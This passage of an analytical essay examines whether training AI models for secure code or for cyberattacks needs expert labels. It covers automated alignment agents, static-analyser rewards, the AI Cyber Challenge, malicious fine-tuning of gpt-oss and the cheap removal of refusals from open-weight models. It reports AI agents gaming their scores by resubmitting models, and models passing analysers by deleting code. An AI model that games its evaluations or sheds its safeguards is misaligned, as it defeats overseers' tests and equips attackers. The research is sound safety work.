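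It is unclear how much leading laboratories rely on scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, state that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether that is true depends on how scalable oversight is defined. One definition they quote covers any effective use of limited human oversight in training. Google's ad-safety method is then a counterexample, since Krause and Chang report that production systems with larger models have cut their training data by a factor of up to 10,000. Constitutional AI would arguably count too. The statement is more plausible for formal protocols such as debate, but laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so a lack of documentation is only weak evidence that they don't use such protocols.

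### Models that search for training methods

Models can also take over designing the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in a document or a program's output. The last two matter directly in security.

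For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from three to five public tests. The agents could build on one another's results but couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate check rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

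The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. The top method for each problem also improved the result on a test the agents had never optimised for, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

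The comparison favours the agents because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while each person submitted an idea without testing it. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%, but the second figure is an average over six people's ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be roughly eight points too high. The researchers acknowledge this bias and treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

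Another experiment is closer to how a laboratory might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual safety training. The best dataset, found after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, had about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the automated audit that produced these scores had also guided the search, and it covered only the ten chosen problems. Anthropic calls the dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure has to deal with much more than those ten problems.

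This is strong evidence that training a behaviour doesn't always take a large set of expert labels. The expert judgement came from the tests, which people had written in advance. The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, so expert advice on methods seems to have added little. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a developer who wanted to train a new security behaviour this way would need experts to write several good tests of it. The agents could then do much of the remaining work. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

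Experts can only write tests for failures they know about. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. An automated researcher could have used such a test to improve the model, but someone would have had to think of the test first.

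Earlier results also give reason for caution. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The copies beat a human team, but The Decoder reported that the results did not hold up in production.

A deeper objection from Bowkis and colleagues concerns mistakes that copies of a model have in common. The copies share training data and parameters, so on work that is hard to check they may all make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Ten papers that all rest on the same false assumption look like ten pieces of evidence but may amount to little more than one. The problem also affects the use of models as raters. If any two of n judges have errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of

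n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies of a model are worth 1.8 independent judges, and a thousand copies are worth barely two.

The agents in the August study did converge on similar ideas. On sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This convergence did no visible harm because the tests could show whether the method worked. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 caught the cheating when it reviewed the transcripts, but these agents made little effort to hide it.

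Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of scalable oversight will solve the problem. A debate or a critic can break a difficult question into smaller ones, but some of those will still need judgement, and someone has to combine the answers without counting a shared mistake several times. Their argument is mainly about proving that a very advanced AI system is safe, which is much harder than finding a missing name check. In security, it applies most clearly to borderline requests, where experts disagree and later events may not show who was right. For a known flaw in code, the premise that only expert judgement can supply the labels is weak, because an expert can describe the flaw once and then check a sample of the model's labels.

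## Automatic checks in place of experts, and whether they help attackers more than defenders

Programs, like people and AI models, can judge whether code is secure, and each label costs almost nothing. If these labels are accurate enough, labels for secure code don't have to come from experts.

### Turning a check into a reward

Compilers, test suites and static analysers can each supply a reward, but they catch different faults, so a developer needs more than one of them. A login page with an SQL injection vulnerability will usually compile, and it will pass its tests unless one of them includes the attack. The analyser may catch the flaw, but it can't check whether the page logs anyone in.

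Sijwali (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined tests and an analyser in a single reward:

R = α × R_func + β × R_sec

R_func measures how well the program works, R_sec measures how secure it is, and α and β are their weights. Because the model's programs rarely passed any tests, Sijwali gave partial credit for valid syntax, running successfully and producing some output. In a small pilot, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%, and 5% passed at least one test. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, found nothing wrong with any of the programs, so the security score was perfect even though nearly all of them failed every test.

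Training on the weighted sum can even favour a useless program over a working one. Suppose both weights are 0.5. A program that runs but does nothing useful gets 0.3 for function and 1 for security, for a total of 0.65. A program that works perfectly but triggers a false alarm gets 1 for function and 0 for security, for a total of 0.5.

Analysers also have three practical drawbacks as rewards, according to Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, the best ones are too slow to score thousands of answers at every training step, and many need a complete program that compiles, while models often write a single function. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also treats the choice of reward for source code analysis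 as an open problem.

### ProSec

One way to avoid the slowness is to run the analyser before training and use its results to build a set of comparisons. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this because real examples of vulnerable code and its repair are scarce. An earlier project, SafeCoder, got only 465 usable entries from 145 million recorded code changes on GitHub. Xu and colleagues suggest that programmers avoid most insecure practices before they save their work, so the mistakes never appear in public data.

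ProSec makes its own examples, starting from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw found in software.

1. For each weakness and programming language, a general language model lists situations in which the flaw might arise and works them into ordinary programming tasks. A program then groups similar tasks and keeps a varied selection, 2,000 out of 10,000 for each weakness.
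2. The model that is to be trained answers each task several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers.
3. The same model receives its vulnerable code with a description of the flaw and tries to fix it. The analyser selects the fixes that it no longer flags.
4. Each fix and its vulnerable original become a pair, with the fix as the preferred answer. A second set of pairs covers ordinary tasks and prefers the ordinary code to the fixed code, so that the model doesn't learn to add the same precaution everywhere.
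5. The model trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

The expert judgement in this process comes from the people who wrote the catalogue and the analyser's rules, and nobody labels individual programs. Generating the tasks costs about $5 per weakness.

ProSec reduced the share of vulnerable code from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B, two small open-weight models. Training on SafeCoder's data reduced it only to 44.7% and 40.3%, respectively. ProSec's dataset was about seven times larger, but size explains only part of its advantage. In a smaller test with Phi-3-mini, training on a random subset of ProSec's data the same size as SafeCoder's preserved about half of the lead.

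Both models did at least as well as before on general programming tests, but this depended on the second set of pairs. The safest model by the analyser's measure was trained with only a tenth of that set. Its rate of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but its success on programming tasks also fell, to 15%. With seven tenths of the set, the rate of vulnerable code was 26% and the success rate was 45%.

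The analyser that chose the training pairs and the benchmark that scored the results both derive from PurpleLlama, a Meta project. A model that had learned nothing about security except how to avoid the patterns PurpleLlama checks for would therefore have scored well.

Developers can also run an analyser after training, whenever the model writes code. Xu and colleagues tried this with the original Phi-3-mini, asking it to revise any code that the analyser flagged. Five rounds of revision worked about as well as ProSec. Ten worked better, reducing vulnerable code to 19%, compared with 25% for ProSec, but each round adds delay and cost. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) found that models that follow instructions very well repaired their code well when given such warnings, and did even better when another model explained the warning first.

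### When the totals agree but the verdicts don't

All of this relies on the analyser being right about individual programs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tested that on 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o had written for tasks designed to provoke a particular weakness. Two trained reviewers, supervised by a faculty expert, checked each sample for that weakness and judged 61% secure. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, was right about only 65% of the samples, even though it passed a similar share (60%).

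Those figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 samples:

| Reviewers' verdict | Semgrep passed | Semgrep flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 43 | 18 | 61 |
| Vulnerable | 17 | 22 | 39 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Semgrep passed 17 vulnerable samples and flagged 18 secure ones, so the totals nearly match even though 35 verdicts are wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.27. If a developer discarded every sample Semgrep flagged, 28% of the remaining samples would still be vulnerable, compared with 39% at the start.

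CodeQL, another popular analyser, passed 80% of the samples and judged 61% of all samples correctly. A program that passed every sample would have been right just as often. The paper's other accuracy figures imply slightly different rates, about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, but neither tool would be a dependable rater. The reviewers looked for only one weakness per sample, so code they called secure may have had other flaws.

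One of the missed flaws was in code meant to send visitors only to pages on a trusted site. The code checked that the address began with the trusted name, but an attacker could put that name in front of an @ sign and a different site after it. The analysers didn't flag the code, and GPT-4o often presented it as secure. When the researchers mentioned the risk of unsafe redirects, the model found the flaw and fixed it. An expert's hint had also been enough for some of the human reviewers in the earlier experiments.

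Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that CodeQL rated nearly all the code in their tests as secure, while on one benchmark two other analysers put the secure share about 25 percentage points lower. In a small sample that they checked by hand, 21 programs were vulnerable. CodeQL caught 2 of them, and the other two analysers caught 3 and 9. Two language models caught 20 and 21, but they also flagged nearly all the secure programs, so they were little better at telling secure programs from vulnerable ones.

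### Secure code that doesn't work

The easiest way to pass an analyser's checks is to write less code, since an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues tested four methods for making models write safer code, two of which involve training the model. They inspected 183 cases in which a method had turned a working but vulnerable program into one that passed the analysers but no longer worked. In about 78% of these cases, the method had removed the code around the flaw.

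Earlier evaluations often missed this because they measured security on one set of tasks and usefulness on another. Wu and colleagues measured both on the same tasks when they retested ProSec and SafeCoder against their own method, SecCoderX. The table's last column counts code only to the extent that it is both safe and working.

| Model and training | Safe | Working | Safe and working |
|---|---|---|---|
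| CodeLlama-7B, original | 44.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| with SafeCoder | 50.0% | 30.9% | 17.2% |
| with ProSec | 46.5% | 20.7% | 11.6% |
| with SecCoderX | 49.0% | 41.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, original | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| with SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| with ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| with SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

Training with ProSec nearly halved CodeLlama-7B's score for producing working code on security-related tasks. The model still solved 26% of the problems in HumanEval+, a test of general programming, at the first attempt, the same as before training. Both groups' results can be right, because Xu and colleagues measured usefulness on general problems.

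The security gains also depended on the benchmark. In the retest, ProSec raised all three models' safety scores on the benchmark from PurpleLlama but lowered them on the other, CWEval, as one would expect if the models had partly learned to satisfy one analyser. However, a group with a competing method ran the retest, and an AI judge estimated whether the code worked on the PurpleLlama tasks, which have no unit tests.

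SecCoderX's reward is meant to keep the coding model from deleting code. A separate eight-billion-parameter model judges whether the code has the weakness that the task was designed to provoke. Secure code scores 2 points and vulnerable code scores none. The reward also compares the new code with what the coding model wrote before training. A similar length adds 1 point, losing more than half of the lines subtracts 2, and a similar structure multiplies the gain. Under the full formula, an empty but correctly formatted answer scores −3, a vulnerable answer of the right length scores 2, and a secure one that keeps 80% of the original structure scores 7.6.

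This reward improved security with almost no loss of function, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But the reward protects function only if the original answer worked, and almost half of the code in the table was still unsafe. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) report similar success from first teaching a model written security rules and then using reinforcement learning with several rewards. The model wrote safer code, kept its programming ability and refused fewer harmless requests.

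For secure code, then, the fourth premise is weak where an analyser has a good rule for the flaw and tests can confirm that the program still works. It is stronger for flaws that no analyser covers, because training on the analyser's results does not teach the model to avoid them. The models in these experiments are small and old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's leading systems, but a stronger model would be better at finding whatever an analyser overlooks.

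### Why attacks are easier to reward

Automatic checks may be much better at recognising a successful attack than at recognising safe code. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observing a single break-in is enough to show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. That would require ruling out every attack that anyone might try, including those nobody has thought of yet.

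By this argument, developers can reward attack skill cheaply and reliably during training, but rewarding safety is either expensive or unreliable. A program can check whether an attack on a practice target worked, and it will rarely be wrong. No program can confirm nearly as reliably that a piece of code is safe. The same money should therefore buy more improvement in attacking than in writing secure code.

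If only one input in a million triggers a flaw, a defender who tries a million random inputs still has a 37% chance of missing it. An attacker who has already found such an input can prove it works by running it once.

Labels from a code analyser are also less reliable than reports that an attack succeeded. By the formula used earlier for inaccurate raters, a verdict that is right 65% of the time, like Semgrep's, carries about 9% of the information in a perfect one. A developer would need about 11 such verdicts to match one reliable report of a successful attack. The real number would be higher, because the formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and an analyser will miss the same flaw every time.

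Herley also concludes in an interview, IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, that if nobody can prove a system is secure, nobody can prove a precaution is unnecessary. No event exposes a safety rule as too strict the way a break-in exposes one as too lax. Defenders' complaints can show that a strict rule hinders their work, but not that the model would have been safe without it.

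### Defenders can use the same reward

Automatic checks also help defenders, because much of a defender's work is finding flaws. An input that crashes a program proves the flaw to both the program's owner and an attacker. After a repair, the owner can run the same input again to see whether it still causes a crash.

From 2023 to 2025, the US military's research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest built around such checks. According to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours in the final. The systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software written in C and Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

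A proof of a flaw, which is an input that made the program crash or misbehave, earned up to 2 points. A patch earned up to 6, but it had to remove the flaw and keep the program working, so teams could not simply delete the flawed code. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs that all the teams had found. This catches many narrow repairs that block only one version of an attack, although a patch can still fail against a version that no team found.

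According to DARPA, the organisers had inserted 70 artificial flaws, of which the teams found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The slides from the award ceremony, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give the same percentages. DARPA's results page instead gives 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63 flaws. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, after leaving out five projects that did not count towards the score.

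DARPA's figures for the semifinal a year earlier were only 37% and 25%. The improvement is large, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself to get credit for patching it, which held back systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them.

ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. A successful task cost about $152 on average.

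These results show that a program can score defensive work cheaply, but they don't show how much a model would learn from training on the scores. The teams combined commercial language models with older tools, especially fuzzers, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs. The detector that Wu and colleagues built for SecCoderX provides more direct evidence about training. After training on worked explanations, it caught 63% of the flaws in four benchmarks, and 64% of its warnings were right. Reinforcement learning raised the share of flaws caught to 81% but lowered the share of correct warnings to 59%. The reward came from existing labels of vulnerable and safe code, so this training still drew on earlier human judgement.

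Better bug-finding helps both attackers and defenders. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, explains that the contest's rules required the finalists to publish their systems. Attackers can therefore use them too. Defenders have an advantage because they can search new code before releasing it. Some of the contest's tasks began when a programmer proposed a change, often before an outsider would have anything to attack.

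That advantage disappears once vulnerable software is in use, because a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it in the meantime. Training better defensive models will do little to shorten that delay if a hospital can't take its equipment out of service.

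### What practice attacks leave out

A reward for success on practice targets covers only part of a real attack. The AI Cyber Challenge accepted a crash as proof of a vulnerability, but an attacker has to do much more than cause a crash to control a computer. An intruder may also have to avoid notice, work out which machines matter and decide when to stop. A program can't score these skills as easily as it can detect a crash.

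Practice can also penalize failure far less than a real attack would. Zhang and colleagues report that a system with half of its submissions correct lost only 6% of its points on a challenge. That penalty suits a contest meant to encourage exploration, but a real intruder who failed half the time might set off an alarm and lose access. A model trained under such lenient rules could therefore learn habits that would get it detected.

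This objection limits the asymmetry argument but does not defeat it. A criminal group or state that already has skilled people could have them supply the judgement and use the model for the parts that a program can check. A more realistic exercise could also penalise detection. It would then reward evading that exercise's alarms, which carries the same risk of over-optimisation that defenders face with Semgrep. OpenAI has tested what this kind of training adds to an open-weight model's abilities, and the results matter more for the dual-use argument than any contest scores.

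### When a proof can replace a test

Defenders can sometimes use formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a program has a stated property for every possible input. A proof checker can confirm each step automatically. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, traces the approach to a system of rules that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Where such proofs are practical, they give defenders a training reward as dependable as the attacker's, because the checker either accepts or rejects each proof.

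CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematically verified core, shows how well formal verification can work. *The HACMS program*, a paper on using formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs, describes tests in which the researcher John Regehr found 325 bugs in various C compilers. CompCert had a few too, but they were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the developers' model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

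A proof is only as good as its assumptions and the property it establishes. If an expert defines a secure connection as an encrypted one and forgets to require a check of the server's name, a program can satisfy the definition and still connect to an attacker. Someone with security expertise has to write the definition, but only once for each property, and they can correct it later.

No compiler, test or proof can establish whether a request is legitimate, such as whether the person asking for a network scanner has permission to use it. Automatic checks can therefore replace much of the expert labelling for code, but very little of it for borderline requests, which someone training a model to attack doesn't need to label.

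## Training a model to be more dangerous: what money can buy

The dual-use argument rests on the premises that feedback-based training works the same way whatever behavior it rewards, and that a well-funded actor can buy what it needs to do the training. The refusal example illustrates the first premise. With β at 0.5, training raised a model's refusal rate from 50% to 88%, and swapping the two scores would instead lower it to about 12%.

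But someone who downloads a finished model starts with one that refuses more than 50% of the time, because the developer has already trained it to refuse. If it refuses 88% of the time, training on the swapped scores with β at 0.5 only brings it back to 50%. The attacker has to halve β to 0.25 to reach 12%. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time would still refuse 99.3% of the time with β at 0.5, but only about 4% with β at 0.1. Safety training therefore offers some resistance, but the attacker can overcome it by lowering β, which lets the model move further from its starting point. A model that moves too far may also lose abilities the attacker wants.

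### Two reversed rewards

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Raters picked the best of four continuations, and about 5,000 of these choices were enough. During one experiment, a change to OpenAI's code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that raters would like least. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English.

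The raters followed their instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, but training rewarded the text they scored low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The episode suggests that good expert labels on dangerous answers would also be useful to someone who wanted more of those answers.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals discovers drugs with AI software that designs molecules and normally gives lower scores to those it predicts will be toxic. For a conference presentation on misuse, the company's scientists reversed this reward so that the software favoured toxicity. Tech Brew (2022) reported that in under six hours the software designed 40,000 molecules that met the company's toxicity threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that might be even more toxic.

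Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug discovery, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but not how toxic the new compounds were. Some of the most extreme scores may have been errors, so an attacker would need chemists and a laboratory to find out which molecules worked. Still, the software found known nerve agents, so its scores must have partly reflected real toxicity.

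### Willingness and ability

Both cases are good evidence for the premise of indifference, but reversing the reward only changed how the systems used abilities they already had. GPT-2 could already write explicit text, and the drug software could already design molecules and predict whether they were toxic.

The best model for an attacker is both willing and able. Willingness here means how often a model complies with harmful requests, and ability means how good its help is when it does. A model that agrees to write ransomware but produces broken code is willing but not able.

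The formula from the refusal example helps explain why ability is harder to train. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high its score. Suppose a model produces a working attack once in a million attempts. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and β is 0.1, the optimal success rate is about 2%. But training can only reward successes that occur, and at the starting rate the attacker would need about a million attempts to see one. Removing a refusal is usually much easier because the model can already comply.

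### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tested both kinds of change on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it was preparing to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observed that developers usually reported how often the released version of such a model refused unsafe requests. That gives little idea of what the model could do after further training, so the team did the malicious fine-tuning itself.

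The researchers assumed an adversary with skilled staff, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It closely matches the well-funded actor in the dual-use argument. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which most outsiders wouldn't have had.

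The team easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

In biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and solve specialist tasks. Its scores rose substantially on several tests. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from browsing and from no longer refusing. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training data for that skill.

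The retrained model was about as capable in biology as OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

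Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system or decodes a file to find hidden text. On harder, professional-level challenges that the model hadn't trained on, its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No model solved any of the five simulated networks without hints, although the researchers classed four of them as easy.

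The methods that had worked in biology helped little in cybersecurity. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused the cyber tests. Browsing didn't help much either, since the retrained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general tasks of this kind, so a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

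An attacker could compensate for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A group searching published source code on its own computers might be able to make that many attempts. On a live system, the group would have about a 2.5% chance of making 367 attempts undetected, even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of being noticed.

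OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. However, the researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The adversary in the study also had very little to train on, which is a more serious reason to doubt the reassuring result.

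### Attackers need experts too

Wallace and colleagues list their small, incomplete training sets as a limitation and say that collecting data for advanced skills takes careful curation by experts. Their cyber challenges covered cryptography well but included no real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. The researchers add that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the biology data.

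A shortage of experts therefore limits attackers as well as defenders, though at a different stage. Attackers have an advantage because a program can easily check whether an attack on a practice target worked, but someone has to build the target. Suppose an expert, paid the $150 an hour used in the labelling budgets, needs 20 hours to create and test a realistic one. Each target then costs $3,000, and 264 cost $792,000, a large expense even for an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. OpenAI avoided this expense by using challenges from public competitions, which are free but less realistic.

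Attackers may be able to save money. They can reuse a practice target for thousands of attempts, and it doesn't go out of date when a company changes its policy on refusals. They could also train their own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. This passes on some of what the stronger model's developer paid experts to teach it. Forkast reports that in July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly distilling one of Anthropic's models on a large scale. The US government is still investigating. If the accusation is true, it is evidence that a company can obtain some expert knowledge without hiring the experts, but it doesn't show that Moonshot wanted to build something harmful.

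People who use a model for attacks may also need experts. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, produced 759 crashes that might have pointed to new flaws, but that manual checking confirmed only 9 as previously unknown vulnerabilities. If an expert spent half an hour on each crash, at the same hourly rate, the checking would cost about $57,000, or $6,300 per confirmed vulnerability. A model that could do the checking itself would save its user much of that money.

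### What has changed since the gpt-oss study

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared them with closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

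The open models were also cheaper. On one simulated company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far through the network as the others. But on the short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the companies' advertised prices, and an attacker running a model on private hardware might pay more.

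Later that month, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company released its weights. In their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the models had to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. They also attacked The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete. The scores in the first column come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

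| Model | Score on browser exploits | Full control of the target | Average step reached on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US closed models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts. One success shows that it can be done, but with so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The simulation was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. A low average also doesn't show why a model stalled. AISI says a model may lack hacking skill or be unable to keep a long plan going, which was the main weakness of gpt-oss.

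Better open models may have been better from the start, so none of this shows what further training contributes. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is more relevant. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

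Anthropic later compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had kept from general release because of its hacking skills. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 produced complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks, Mythos on 6%, and GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, on none.

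Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter control of AI, so it has reasons to emphasise the danger. But its results agree with those of CAISI, which in September rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities as very strong for an open-weight model. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the practice tasks, because Z.ai described these abilities as "emergent" in its announcement, which suggests that better general coding skills also contributed. Even so, GLM-5.3 is much stronger evidence than gpt-oss that a company with enough money and expertise can use further training to make a model better at cyberattacks.

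The best closed models have also improved. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated network with no planned route through it. Both succeeded in every completed run, and the cheaper one, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically cost $168 per success. The network had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. An attacker who wants the best model may therefore find it harder to get access than to pay for it.

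### Does wealth matter if open models already comply?

A rich attacker may have little advantage over a poor one if anyone can download a capable model that complies with harmful requests. In cybersecurity, the downloadable models that have been tested mostly do comply. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

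GLM-5.3 is a partial exception. As released, it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. But according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU hours, worth roughly $4,400, to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate to between 2% and 12% on three tests, with little loss of ability.

Only one person has to pay that cost, because others can copy the modified model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release, and that thousands of such versions of various models are available on Hugging Face. Whether developers can make refusals harder to remove is a separate question.

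The objection is weaker for ability. Money helps an attacker to the extent that it buys a better model than the best free one. In OpenAI's study, that advantage was small in biology and close to zero in cybersecurity. Z.ai's training seems to have produced a much larger gain, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after two weeks of safety testing with selected partners, which made the improved model free to everyone, including attackers.

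A state that trained a similar model in secret could keep the advantage to itself for a while. If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, a secret model that matched the best closed one would stay ahead of open models for about half a year. The state would then have to pay for more training to keep its lead.

The table compares three attackers with invented budgets. It uses Anthropic's cost for removing refusals, AISI's figure of $46 for a long run of GLM-5.2, and the $3,000 practice target assumed earlier.

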